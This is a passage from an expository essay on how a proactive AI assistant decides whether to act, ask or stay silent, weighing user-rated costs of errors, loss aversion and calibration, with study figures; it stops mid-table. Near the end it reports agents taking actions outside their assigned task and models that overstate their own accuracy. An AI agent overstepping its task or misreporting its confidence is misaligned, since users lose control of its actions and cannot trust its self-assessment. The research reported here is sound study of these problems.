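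Participants saw counts instead of percentages because earlier research suggested that people reason better with counts. In one scenario, someone uses their clothes dryer ten times in three months. An electricity monitor reports eight of these uses correctly, attributes the other two to a different appliance, and twice reports the dryer when something else is running. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to find this accuracy acceptable.

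Kay and colleagues then looked for a combination of precision (P) and recall (R) that predicted whether people would accept a system. The best of the three they tried was a weighted geometric mean:

P^α × R^(1 − α)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Above 0.5, precision matters more to people's ratings, and below 0.5, recall does. The fitted weights were as follows:

| Application | Who rated it | Weight on precision (α) |
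|---|---|---|
| Electricity monitor | First group (26 people) | 0.49 |
| App for finding colleagues at work | First group | 0.49 |
| Home alarm that texts the owner | First group | 0.30 |
| Home alarm that texts the owner | Second group (24 people) | 0.42 |
| Home alarm that calls the police | Second group | 0.53 |

The two alarms differ only in whether they respond to a stranger by sending a text message or calling the police. The second group put more weight on precision for the alarm that called the police, as we would expect when a false alarm brings officers to the door. The difference was 0.12, with a 95 percent interval from 0.01 to 0.22, so its direction is fairly well supported but its size is very uncertain. The two groups' weights for the text-message alarm also differed by 0.12, although Kay and colleagues consider those estimates consistent with each other.

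### Why the weight is not a cost ratio

It is tempting to read a weight of 0.53 as meaning that a false alarm is 0.53/0.47, or 1.13, times as bad as a miss. This is true only for a system that raises no false alarms to begin with. Suppose a designer makes the alarm slightly more sensitive, so that it catches more real intruders but also raises more false alarms. The weighted mean stays the same if the number of extra false alarms for each extra intruder caught is

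1/(αP) − 1

This ratio is the number of false alarms people would accept to avoid one miss, according to the fitted weight. If α is 0.53 and precision is 1, the ratio is about 0.9, so a false alarm is slightly worse than a miss. If precision is 0.5, the ratio is about 2.8, so a false alarm is about a third as bad as a miss. The ratio changes by a factor of about three even though the people and the weight are the same.

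In an expected-utility calculation, F/M should not depend on how accurate the system is. A needless visit annoys the police just as much, and a burglar takes just as much, whether the alarm is usually right or usually wrong. The costs do change if the police stop responding to an unreliable alarm, but α was not designed to measure that. So a designer should not replace F/M with α/(1 − α) in the threshold formula.

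Kay and colleagues also deliberately left out of the weight how often the system correctly stays silent, because it is unclear what a silent alarm means to a homeowner on a night when nobody breaks in. A designer who wants to estimate F/M could keep the same scenarios, fit people's ratings to the numbers of false alarms and misses, and divide the effect of one extra false alarm by the effect of one extra miss. This works as long as each further error of the same kind lowers the rating by about the same amount.

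Any such survey relies on people imagining an experience. In a second study, Kay and colleagues asked 22 people to rate weather services they already used, and then one of those services at various imagined levels of accuracy. People rated the real services higher than imagined ones with the same accuracy, and their ratings varied less. This may be partly because people who could not stand a service's mistakes had stopped using it. The model's predictions for the real services were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale, only slightly better than the 1.09 points from always guessing the middle rating.

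When asked directly, 88 percent of the same people said that rain the forecast had missed was worse than predicted rain that never came. A question like this is easy to answer and clearly shows which error people mind more, but it doesn't show how much more, which the threshold formula requires.

### Inferring costs from what users do

Records of what users accept, dismiss and undo don't require users to imagine an experience. Horvitz's program LookOut learned from such records. If a user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored the message as relevant to scheduling and recorded how long the user had spent reading it. These data help a designer estimate the goal probability and decide when the assistant should step in, but they don't show how bad an error is. To measure that, the designer needs cases in which users accept more of one drawback to avoid another.

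A user's settings can help estimate how much they mind each kind of error. Suppose a user lets the assistant create entries automatically from colleagues' emails, where it is right 9 times in 10, but turns this off for emails from outside the company, where it is right 3 times in 4. Suppose also that the assistant cannot ask, and that the user roughly knows these rates and minds a given error equally for both kinds of email. Then the action threshold is between 0.75 and 0.90, so a wrong action is between 3 and 9 times as bad as missed help for this user.

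Individual responses are harder to interpret. An undo is good evidence that the user didn't want the action, and the time spent on repairs gives a lower limit for F. If there is no undo, the user may have been happy with the entry or may not have noticed it. Someone who dismisses a question may have wanted the entry but been too busy to answer. Users who mind errors most also tend to drop out of the log because they turn the feature off. When the assistant stays silent, there is usually nothing to record.

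Users may accept a suggestion without being sure it is right. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed 225 people classifiers that sorted sentences by whether the writer was describing a laptop or a jacket. Some sentences could have been about either, such as a sentence about buying a new cheap one. On ten of these, one classifier gave the correct label only twice, but participants agreed with it 67 percent of the time. Several said they had agreed whenever they were in doubt. A user who confirms a suggested calendar entry may also just see no reason to object, so a designer who treats every confirmation as a success will underestimate how often the assistant is wrong.

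### A scheduling assistant with more false alarms or more misses

Kocielnik and colleagues tested how people react to the two kinds of error by letting them use a scheduling assistant that made both. The assistant ran in a copy of Outlook's web page and highlighted sentences that seemed to request a meeting. When the user clicked a highlighted sentence, the assistant offered to add the meeting to the calendar with the date and time filled in. If it missed a request, the user had to schedule the meeting by hand.

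Participants handled 20 emails with one of two versions, each right about 10 of them. They made opposite kinds of errors:

| | Version that avoided false positives | Version that avoided misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests correctly highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False highlights | 2 | 8 |
| Missed requests | 8 | 2 |

Kocielnik and colleagues found that people were more accepting of an assistant that avoided misses than of one that avoided false positives. They had expected the opposite, which they describe as the common belief among practitioners. They analysed the 325 of 400 participants who passed attention checks. Participants who used the version that avoided misses gave it an average acceptance score of 5.65 out of 7, compared with 5.12 for the version that avoided false positives. The score combined five questions, such as whether they would use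 the assistant and whether they found it annoying. Participants also rated the version that avoided misses as 13.4 percentage points more accurate, although both versions were right half the time.

The two versions differed by about 0.4 standard deviations in acceptance and about 0.6 in perceived accuracy. These effects are moderate, and many people who used the less popular version still rated it above the other version's average.

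An earlier study in the same paper, with 150 people, tested ways of preparing users for an imperfect assistant, such as telling them it was 50 percent accurate, showing them examples of its decisions, or giving them the slider. It did not compare the two kinds of error, but in the larger study, this preparation seems to have narrowed the gap between them. Among people who received no preparation, average acceptance was 6.02 for the version that avoided misses and 4.56 for the other. With one kind of preparation, the averages were 5.57 and 5.23. The unprepared groups had only 21 and 23 people and already differed somewhat before using the assistant, so the larger gap is uncertain. Users' expectations may still affect how much they mind an error, even when it causes the same amount of work.

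Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that people preferred false positives because they were easy to recover from. A user can ignore a false highlight, but after a missed request they have to read the email more carefully and enter the meeting by hand. This is plausible, though the experiment did not vary how hard it was to recover. The counts in the table also imply that users of the version that avoided false positives had 13 real meeting requests to deal with, while the others had 7. The extra scheduling may partly explain that version's lower acceptance.

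A false highlight from the calendar assistant is more like a needless question than a wrong action, because nothing happens until the user clicks. The study therefore gives some support for setting a low value for the lower threshold, which separates staying silent from offering help, but none for setting a low value for the upper threshold. If each false positive had sent out invitations, users might well have preferred the version with fewer false positives.

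Interviews with software engineers also suggest that users mind errors less when they can recover from them. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Perfection Not Required?*, asked 11 engineers about a tool that translates code between programming languages. The engineers worried about flawed translations, but less so because they expected code review and testing to catch mistakes before the code went into a product.

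### Obvious mistakes and dangerous ones

Two errors of the same kind can affect users differently. Papenmeier and colleagues gave three groups classifiers that each got 8 of 30 sentences wrong, an accuracy of 73 percent. Participants judged the classifier to be 66 percent accurate when the errors were on sentences that people find easy, 73 percent when they were on difficult sentences, and 78 percent when they were on sentences that nobody could classify with confidence.

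This experiment shows that a rating can depend on how obvious a mistake is. A user will probably be more annoyed if the assistant creates an entry from an email that plainly cancels a meeting than if it misreads a vague one, even if the two entries take the same time to remove. A designer who asks users about only one of these cases could overestimate or underestimate F. The experiment does not show whether people mind false alarms or misses more, because calling a laptop a jacket is no worse than the reverse.

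Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, compared false alarms with misses. In one experiment, 33 people watched short sequences of images taken near railway tracks, in which a simulated detector had highlighted the people it found. They rated its performance from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95.1 for perfect detection, 78.8 for sequences with false alarms, and 65.3 for sequences with misses. False alarms therefore lowered the average rating by about 16 points, and misses lowered it by about 30.

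Much of this difference came from where the missed people were standing:

| Position | Rating after a miss | Rating after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, less than 40 metres away | 38.3 | Not tested |
| Outside its path, less than 40 metres away | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Outside its path, 40 to 80 metres away | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Outside its path, more than 80 metres away | 80.1 | 81.8 |

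Beyond 40 metres and outside the train's path, participants' ratings of the two kinds of error did not differ significantly. Müller had told participants that the detector could not assess danger and that its only task was to find people, but they still marked it down heavily for missing someone on the tracks. This is arguably unfair as a judgment of how well the detector did its task, but it is close to what a designer needs to estimate M, which includes the consequences of a miss.

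The size of the drop in ratings also depended on how Müller asked for them. When people rated each image separately and she averaged the results, a miss lowered the rating by about 19 points and a false alarm by about 11, both around a third less than when people rated the sequence as a whole. But the ratio between the two barely changed, from 1.8 to 1.7. This is encouraging, though only a single case, because setting a threshold requires only the ratio.

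A third experiment, with 33 new people, combined the two errors. Adding a false alarm to a sequence that already contained a miss lowered the rating by only 6 points, compared with 16 for a false alarm alone in the earlier experiment. Expected-utility calculations normally add up the harm from separate errors, so using ratings of a system that already makes many mistakes could understate the harm of another wrong action. The participants also judged the detector from outside, as an inspector would, and someone who has to deal with the errors might weigh them differently.

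### Comparing actions, questions and silence in the same people

A designer needs to know how the same user would compare a wrong action nobody asked for, a needless question, and missed help. If different people judge each error, differences in how they use the rating scale can hide real differences in how much users mind the errors, or be mistaken for them. Several recent studies make part of this comparison, but none has the same people judge all three errors.

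In a survey by Mittal and colleagues, each participant considered five types of agent failure. For each type, they read a definition and an example, then answered questions about how they saw it and how they would respond. Participants who had experienced that type of failure also described what had happened. Researchers can therefore compare a person's reactions to different failures. However, the failures all come from tasks that users gave an agent, so the survey does not cover an assistant that stays silent when it could have offered help.

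In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, participants used a conversational assistant for three everyday decisions and received one response that met all their requirements and two that each contained a planted mistake. The assistant asked questions first for some participants but not for others. Each participant saw both good and bad responses but only one version of the assistant, so the study can show whether questions change people's reactions on average, but it can't give any one person's ratio of q to F.

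Missed help is especially hard to measure because users often do not know that the assistant considered helping. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) addresses this by letting people inspect the assistant's decisions to stay silent as well as those to step in. The study had 16 participants, enough to learn about people's reasons but too few to estimate M reliably.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) has clearer figures on timing, from 30 people familiar with AI agents who chose between different kinds of unrequested help. Only 26.7 percent would accept correct help that competed with what they were doing, but 97.8 percent would accept help the agent prepared while they slept, even if they had to revise it in the morning. When help during the day needed only ten minutes of review and did not interfere with other work or deadlines, 64.4 percent still preferred the overnight version.

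These are choices between descriptions, and a real agent working overnight could cause problems the descriptions leave out. But they suggest that when help arrives can matter more than whether it is fully correct. If so, a designer who measures how much users mind a question or an unwanted window at a quiet time will underestimate how much they mind it when they are busy.

A small study with trade-off questions could fill the remaining gap. After users have experienced each kind of error, the designer asks whether they would rather clean up one unwanted invitation or type in two missed entries. If they choose the two missed entries, the designer raises the number until they change their mind. Someone who would type in three entries but not four has an F/M between 3 and 4. Repeating the procedure with needless questions in place of missed entries gives F/q, which puts F, M and q on one scale.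 People may find it hard to imagine ten or twenty needless questions, so the larger ratios will be less reliable.

### How large the failure weight is

The failure weight compares a loss from a wrong action with an equally large benefit from a right one, so a designer cannot estimate it by asking users to trade off two errors. The designer could instead ask users how many times the assistant would have to save them 5 minutes to make up for one mistake that wastes 5 minutes. A user who answers "twice" has a failure weight of 2.

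The best general estimate is the average of about 2 that Brown and colleagues found. Their narrow interval describes the uncertainty about that average, not how much the weight varies between people or kinds of loss. Critics argue that loss aversion depends on the size of the stakes and on how the experimenter frames the choice, and that small losses may count no more than small gains. A weight of 2 is a reasonable first guess for the designer to test, but a weight of 1 would not be surprising, because most errors by a calendar assistant are small.

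The experiments on false alarms and misses cannot settle this, because the two errors also do different amounts of harm. They do show that loss aversion doesn't always make wrong actions the error people dislike more. If people saw a false alarm as a loss and a miss only as a benefit they never received, a failure weight of 2 would make a false alarm feel twice as bad as an equally harmful miss. But participants in both Kocielnik's and Müller's experiments were harsher on misses. Either they saw misses as losses too, or the misses did enough extra harm to outweigh loss aversion.

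The task can easily change how much an error matters by more than a factor of two. In Müller's experiment with false alarms, the detector lost 15 points for missing a person far from the train and outside its path, but 57, nearly four times as many, for missing one directly in front of it. For the calendar assistant, which error users mind more could depend entirely on what the software lets them undo. With F at 20 minutes and M at 5, a wrong action is four times as bad as missed help. If users could withdraw an invitation before anyone saw it, and dealing with an unwanted entry took only 2 minutes, missed help would be two and a half times as bad as a wrong action. Whether an assistant should adopt users' own weights in full is a separate question, but a designer who measures them should do so for each action, and again when the action becomes easier or harder to undo.

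## Choosing the weights when users punish failures more than they credit successes

Take an assistant that cannot ask, and equal stakes, so that a right action saves the user 5 minutes and a wrong one wastes 5. A user with a failure weight of w counts the wasted minutes as 5w. Acting is then worth 5p − 5w(1 − p) on average, and staying silent is worth nothing. The assistant should act only if the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), exceed w, which gives

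Action threshold with equal stakes = w/(1 + w)

In the calendar example, the stakes are already unequal, so w multiplies F, the 20 minutes that a wrong action wastes. The action threshold becomes wF/(wF + M), and the upper threshold becomes 1 − q/(wF).

| Failure weight | Equal stakes, without questions | Calendar example, without questions | Calendar example, upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.950 |
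| 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

With a weight of 5, an assistant that is 94 percent sure the user wants an entry will ask first if it can, and otherwise leave the user to type it. The lower threshold stays at 0.20 because it does not depend on the penalty for a wrong action.

All this assumes that the user applies the weight only to wrong actions. If missed help also feels like a loss, w multiplies both F and M and cancels out of the action threshold, which returns to 0.80. With a weight of 2 on both errors and no extra weight on questions, the lower threshold falls to 0.10 and the upper one rises to 0.975, so this user wants more questions and less silence. A designer who hears that failures count double therefore has to find out whether that includes missed help.

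### What may lie behind a heavy weight

Suppose fixing an unwanted invitation takes 20 minutes by the designer's measurement, but a user says the assistant would have to save them 60 minutes to make up for one. The user appears to have a failure weight of 3. The designer's response should depend on why the user counts the extra 40 minutes.

Some of the extra weight users put on failures may reflect repair work that the designer overlooked. Timing the repair captures the work of dealing with a cancelled meeting and messaging the guests, but may miss the effect on a guest who turned down other work to attend. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of the ways agents fail their users, points out that an agent can carry an unnoticed error into its later actions, and that wider effects make a failure harder to reverse. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*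 (2026) allows for this when grading agents by counting a change that was neither requested nor permitted as collateral damage if it harms the user more than a reversible change would.

What counts as a proper repair may not be obvious. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 30 people watched pairs of videos in which two agents tried to limit harm that an agent had already done, such as sending a spam email, and judged which agent had done what the situation called for. A designer who times only the quickest fix may leave out work that users consider necessary. F should include that work at its full value, and the work then needs no failure weight.

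The user may also dislike losing time more than they like saving it. In studies of loss aversion, people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains on average, which could explain part of this user's answer. They may feel worse about harm the assistant did than about help it withheld, perhaps because they switched it on. Or they may expect to stop using the assistant if it keeps making mistakes.

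Unrequested help can also be unwelcome in itself. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), people who read descriptions of AI help found unrequested help more threatening to their sense of themselves than help they had asked for. Whether the AI offered first or acted at once made no significant difference. The study used imagined situations, and a null result does not prove that offering and acting are equally threatening. But if they are, the penalty should apply to every question and every action, right or wrong, rather than only through F. Suppose the user finds each one as bad as losing 2 minutes. The penalty then cancels out when we compare asking with acting, so the upper threshold stays at 0.95, but the lower threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.60, and this user needs an assistant that stays silent more often. Raising F instead would only have replaced some unrequested actions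 with unrequested questions.

To help separate these causes, the designer can ask how bad the unwanted invitation would be if somebody else did all the cleaning up, and how bad it would be if the user had sent it by mistake. If the user's answer drops from 60 minutes to 10 in the first case, they were mostly thinking of the work. If it drops only in the second case, they mind that the assistant sent the invitation.

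### The risk that the user gives up on the assistant

A user who turns the assistant off after a wrong action loses the help it would have given them later. If a wrong action adds a 2 percent chance of losing 500 minutes of future help, the expected loss is 10 minutes. Adding this loss to F raises it from 20 to 30 minutes. The upper threshold then rises from 0.95 to 0.97, and the action threshold when the assistant can't ask questions rises from 0.80 to 0.86.

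The 500 minutes should be the user's net loss from leaving, which is the time the assistant would have saved them, minus the time they would have spent on its errors and questions, and minus any time a replacement would save them. A company that enters its lost subscription fees is measuring its own loss. If the assistant wastes more time than it saves, the user gains by leaving and the term is negative.

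The 2 percent is illustrative, but a rough figure is good enough if the assistant can ask. Raising the chance from 0.5 percent to 5 percent only raises the upper threshold from 0.96 to 0.98.

Designers can easily count the loss from abandonment twice. The user who said 60 minutes may already have been assuming that one more unwanted invitation would make them quit the assistant. If the designer adds 10 minutes for abandonment to the 20 minutes of timed repair and then multiplies by the user's apparent weight of 3, F comes to 90 instead of the user's 60. The designer should add the abandonment term to timed repair, not to the user's ratings. Alternatively, the designer can tell users to assume that they will keep the assistant, and add the term afterwards.

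Missed help can also drive users away, since an assistant that rarely does anything is hardly worth keeping. Questions can drive them away too. Suppose that missed help adds a 0.5 percent chance of the user leaving and a question adds 0.1 percent. M then rises to 7.5 and q to 1.5. All three costs are now 1.5 times their original values, so every threshold returns to its original value. The risk of users leaving justifies more caution only to the extent that wrong actions drive users away out of proportion to their other costs.

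Usage records probably exaggerate how much more users punish failures than they credit successes, because the records seldom show missed help. A user who leaves the day after an unwanted invitation is easy to find in the log, but one who leaves after a month of missed meetings looks like someone who never had much use for the assistant. A designer who counts only the departures with a visible cause in the log will make the assistant too cautious.

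### Thresholds based on regret

Medical researchers have worked out thresholds for people who want to avoid regretting a decision. In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010), a physician rates, from 0 to 100, the regret of omission (failing to give a treatment the patient needed) and the regret of commission (giving one the patient did not need). Ratings of 60 and 30 mean that omission is twice as bad, so the physician should treat when the probability of disease is above 30/(30 + 60), or 33 percent.

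This is the formula for the action threshold with ratings in place of costs. Tsalatsanis and colleagues prove that their method of comparing treatment strategies also gives the same formulas as an earlier method based on expected utility. Asking users about regret is therefore another way to get F and M, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. A calendar user who rates an unwanted invitation at 80 and a missed entry at 20 gets the same threshold as before, 0.80.

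The ratings can change the decision. In a worked example about prostate biopsies, Tsalatsanis and colleagues imagine one physician who rates omission at 50 and commission at 10, and another who rates them at 70 and 60. The physicians' thresholds are about 17 and 46 percent, so only the first would consider a biopsy for a patient with a 20 percent chance of cancer. Scales that end at 100 also tend to understate large ratios. Somebody who finds one error twelve times as bad as the other would have to give ratings such as 96 and 8, and many people would probably choose less extreme numbers.

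Regret does not by itself make a person more reluctant to act. In *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, Fujii and Osaki (2018) add a term to each outcome for regret or rejoicing, based on how it compares with the outcome of the other choice. If the term is proportional to the difference between the two outcomes, the threshold does not change. For example, if regret increases each loss by half, the calendar losses rise from 20 and 5 minutes to 30 and 7.5, and the threshold is still 30/37.5, or 0.80.

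The threshold moves if regret grows faster than the loss. If regret grows with the square of the loss, so that a 20-minute loss feels like 40 minutes and a 5-minute loss feels like 6.25, the threshold rises to 0.86. In Fujii and Osaki's example, the larger harm is leaving an illness untreated, so this kind of regret makes people readier to act and lowers the threshold from about 0.31 to 0.20. In both cases, regret makes people more averse to the larger error. The failure weight represents a different reaction, that of a user who feels worse about harm done than about help withheld, even when the two are the same size.

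Regret seems to influence physicians even when they know what expected utility recommends. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, six written cases with information about benefits and harms. The instructions before the first case stated the probability above which treatment was justified. In one case the patient had a 50 percent chance of a clot in the lungs, and expected utility favoured treatment, yet 25 of the 41 withheld it. Thresholds calculated from the participants' own regret ratings matched 31 of the 41 decisions there, compared with 16 for the expected-utility threshold.

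Across all six cases, the advantage of the regret ratings was slight and could have been due to chance (odds ratio 1.49, 95 percent interval 1.00 to 2.23). They did worse than expected utility in one case where the benefits of treatment far outweighed its harms. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that simple calculation errors cannot explain the results. The physicians may instead have cared about something missing from the figures, such as blame for a treatment that goes wrong, or anticipated regret may have led them to treat patients less well. A designer faces the same ambiguity when a user puts a heavy weight on failures.

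### Whether to adopt the user's weights

The simplest policy is to use whatever weight the user gives to failures. Users have to live with the errors, and irritation matters even when it takes none of their time. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, defend a similar view of breast cancer screening. Among 1,000 women over 50, ten years of annual screening prevents one death from the disease but causes 50 to 200 false alarms and 2 to 10 unnecessary breast removals. Some women will accept those harms for that benefit and others will not, and in the paper's view neither choice is wrong. If people may make this decision for themselves, it is hard to see why a designer should overrule them on lower-stakes matters such as calendar invitations.

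But a woman deciding about screening can look at both sets of figures first. The calendar user sees every unwanted invitation and may never notice much of the missed help, so their weight may come from lopsided experience. They may also not want the consequences of that weight. Suppose an assistant that cannot ask handles 100 emails, each with a goal probability of 0.85. With a failure weight of 3, it stays silent on all of them, and the user spends 425 minutes typing 85 entries. If it had acted every time, the user would have spent 300 minutes cleaning up 15 unwanted invitations.

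That suggests counting only the costs the user would endorse on reflection. The designer can show the user the choice between 15 unwanted invitations and 85 entries to type. A user who still prefers to type is treating an unwanted invitation as at least about 5.7 times (85/15) as bad as a missed entry, and the designer has a good reason to respect that preference. Tang and colleagues include long-term benefits in their model only if the user endorses them. They also warn against automatically maximising trust, engagement or acceptance, which they regard as observations to interpret.

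Economists also disagree about whether loss aversion is a genuine preference or a bias. Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, treat this question as a value judgment. In their model, a person's feelings about gains and losses count fully towards their welfare if loss aversion is judged a preference, and not at all if it is judged a bias. They then check which conclusions depend on that judgment. For German workers, a later normal retirement age improved welfare either way, but the case for paying people more to retire later depended heavily on the judgment.

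A designer can run the same check. In the calendar example, F is 20 if the user's extra dislike of failures does not count and 60 if it does, so the upper threshold is 0.95 or 0.98. Under either view, the assistant should ask between 0.20 and 0.95 and act above 0.98. The choice depends on a judgment about loss aversion only for emails between 0.95 and 0.98. If the assistant cannot ask, the disputed range is much wider, from 0.80 to 0.92.

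Reck and Seibold also find that in simple models of loss aversion, lowering the point from which people measure losses improves their welfare under both judgments. This supports having an assistant tell users honestly how often it will be wrong, so that they don't expect perfection and experience an occasional unwanted entry as a loss. It does not justify lowering expectations without limit, and they show that the result can reverse in more complicated models.

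Relying on reflection is difficult because somebody has to decide what counts as reflection. A company that benefits when its assistant does more has an incentive to classify caution as a bias. The way the totals are presented can also influence users' answers. Totals of 425 and 300 minutes make action look better, but they leave out the embarrassment of 15 apologies. Showing counts of errors and letting users judge how bad they are seems fairer than showing only the minutes.

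A more technical approach is to correct users' answers for known distortions. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) does this for two ways of measuring utilities. In one, people state what certain outcome would be as good as a given gamble. In the other, they state what chance of winning would make a gamble as good as a given certain outcome. The two methods should give the same utilities, but they don't. The paper uses estimates from prospect theory, an account of how people actually choose under risk, to correct the results of both methods for loss aversion and for the way people misweight probabilities. In an experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy.

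Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, found a similar result for two common methods of valuing health states. They measured loss aversion and probability weighting directly, and after they corrected for both, the two methods no longer differed significantly for any of the three health states tested. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, extended the approach from students to 150 members of the public.

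For the calendar user, the correction is to divide by the extra weight the user gives to losses. If it takes 60 saved minutes to make up for an unwanted invitation, and losses count double for this user, the invitation counts as a loss of 30 minutes and the upper threshold is 0.97. A designer who instead asked the user to choose between unwanted invitations and missed entries should not divide if the user sees both as losses, because the extra weight applies to both and cancels out.

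If two methods agree after correction, that is good evidence that the correction removes a distortion from at least one of them. It doesn't prove that the corrected values reflect what the user ought to care about, and dividing by the weight already assumes that loss aversion is a bias. An average weight can also be wrong for a particular user. If a user has no loss aversion and really loses 20 minutes to an unwanted invitation, halving their answer gives an F of 10. If the assistant can't ask questions, it would then act above a probability of 0.67 when it should wait for 0.80.

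The designer could avoid the dispute by letting users set the balance, since they know their own circumstances and can change the setting if they don't like the results. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before supervising an agent through a simulated day. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. That may be sensible, since asking is the best option over most of the range in the calendar example, but it gives the designer little information, because a user who wants the assistant to ask when it is 90 percent sure could have an F of 20 or of 200.

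These participants also blocked a smaller share of the agent's actions outside its task than people who approved every action individually, by 20 percentage points (95 percent interval 8 to 32). Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, the participants had approved 133 when the agent asked. Their sense of control did not differ reliably from that of the other groups. The lower blocking rate is weaker evidence against user settings than it appears, because an action outside the task may still be welcome. For example, all 31 people asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight said yes. The researcher also recruited some participants only for the rules group, so assignment was not fully random.

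A combination of these approaches seems best for most assistants. The designer starts from users' measured losses, including repair work and abandonment, with a failure weight of 1. The assistant shows the user roughly how many errors of each kind to expect, and the user can shift the balance, within fixed limits for actions that could do severe harm. If the user keeps a heavier weight after seeing what they lose by it, the assistant should use it. Corrections for loss aversion are then mainly useful when nobody can go over the answers with the user, which is also when Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend them.

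### What it costs to weight failures too heavily

Suppose a wrong action takes 20 minutes of the user's time, but the designer enters 60. An assistant that cannot ask will then act only when the goal probability is above 0.92, although it should act above 0.80. At a goal probability of 0.85, it stays silent and the user loses 4.25 minutes on average, compared with 3 if it had acted. The difference is 1.25 minutes per email. This difference is largest just below 0.92, where the user loses an average of 4.6 minutes through silence and would have lost 1.5 if the assistant had acted.

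The same mistake wastes much less time if the assistant can ask. At 0.96 it asks, which takes 1 minute, when acting would have taken 0.8 minutes on average, so the user loses 12 seconds. However heavy the weight, the user can't lose more than the 1 minute a question takes on any one email, because too much caution can only add an unneeded question. If the assistant can't ask, the user can lose up to the 5 minutes it takes to type the entry.

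If goal probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, entering 60 instead of 20 would waste about 190 minutes over 1,000 emails if the assistant could not ask questions, and about 11 minutes if it could. Tsalatsanis and colleagues call a loss that a decision maker can tolerate "acceptable regret", and they treat two strategies as equivalent if their expected regret differs by no more than that. Many users would presumably tolerate losing 11 minutes over 1,000 emails. These figures are based on each question still taking 1 minute when the assistant asks more often.

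Entering too low a cost is worse. The table gives the minutes a user loses per email from each mistake.

| | Entered as 60, really 20 | Entered as 20, really 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal probability 0.85, assistant cannot ask | 1.25 | 4.75 |
| Goal probability 0.96, assistant can ask | 0.2 | 1.4 |

A designer who is unsure of F should enter its average rather than its highest plausible value, because the expected loss from acting is proportional to F. If 20 and 60 are equally likely, the average is 40, which gives an upper threshold of 0.975. That average already accounts for the possibility that a wrong action loses the user an hour, so adding a safety margin would count it twice.

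## Getting a probability that can be trusted

The thresholds work only if the assistant's probabilities for the user's goals are well calibrated, meaning that they match actual frequencies. Among emails for which the assistant gives a 0.95 probability that the user wants an entry, the user should want one about 95 percent of the time. An assistant with biased probabilities will make poor choices even if the designer has measured every utility correctly.

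### How a bias moves the thresholds

Suppose the calendar assistant always states a probability that is 0.10 too high. It should create an entry without asking only when the true probability is above 0.95, but it does so whenever the true probability is above 0.85. At 0.85, acting loses the user 3 minutes on average, while a question would take 1. The bias triples the range of true probabilities in which the assistant acts without asking, from 0.05 to 0.15.

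The lower threshold falls too, from 0.20 to 0.10, and the assistant asks more needless questions. If it understates the probability by 0.10 instead, it stays silent up to a true probability of 0.30. It also never acts without asking, because its stated probability never passes 0.90. The table compares the two biases over 1,000 emails whose true goal probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| | Silent below | Acts without asking above | Extra minutes lost |
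|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Overstates by 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 125 |
| Understates by 0.10 | 0.30 | Never | 50 |

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a general version of this. Overstating the probability by a constant amount lowers the effective threshold by that amount, and understating it raises the threshold in the same way. The expected cost grows with the bias in either direction.

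A designer who knows the bias can sometimes cancel it by moving the threshold. If the assistant can't ask, it should act when the true probability is above 0.80, so the designer can set the threshold at a stated probability of 0.90. If it can ask, the upper threshold would have to move to 1.05, which no probability can reach. The assistant would state 1.00 for every email with a true probability of 0.90 or more, so no threshold could separate the ones where it should ask from the ones where it should act. A more harmful wrong action requires a higher threshold, which leaves less room to correct a bias this way.

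### The thresholds models use on their own

Telling a language model to act only when it is sure enough leaves the model to set the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models decide when to act. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest kept a booking or whether a lender approved a loan, and then either acted on the prediction or passed the case to a person. Most prompts stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases. The researchers varied this figure to estimate the accuracy at which each model passed the case to a person half the time, which they treat as the model's implicit threshold.

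The implicit thresholds ranged from 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to over 100 percent for two other models. A threshold above 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more often than not even if it were certain to be right. Size and model family predicted the threshold poorly. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91 percent. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't state any costs, but a designer who leaves the choice to the model accepts a threshold that nobody set deliberately.

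The researchers removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 percent. This measure is indirect, since a model may escalate for reasons other than low confidence. Averages can also mislead. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80 percent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on judging whether comments were toxic.

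The researchers also told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which puts the correct threshold for answering at 75 percent confidence. The table shows the percentage of decisions that were correct by that standard.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0 | 64.7 |
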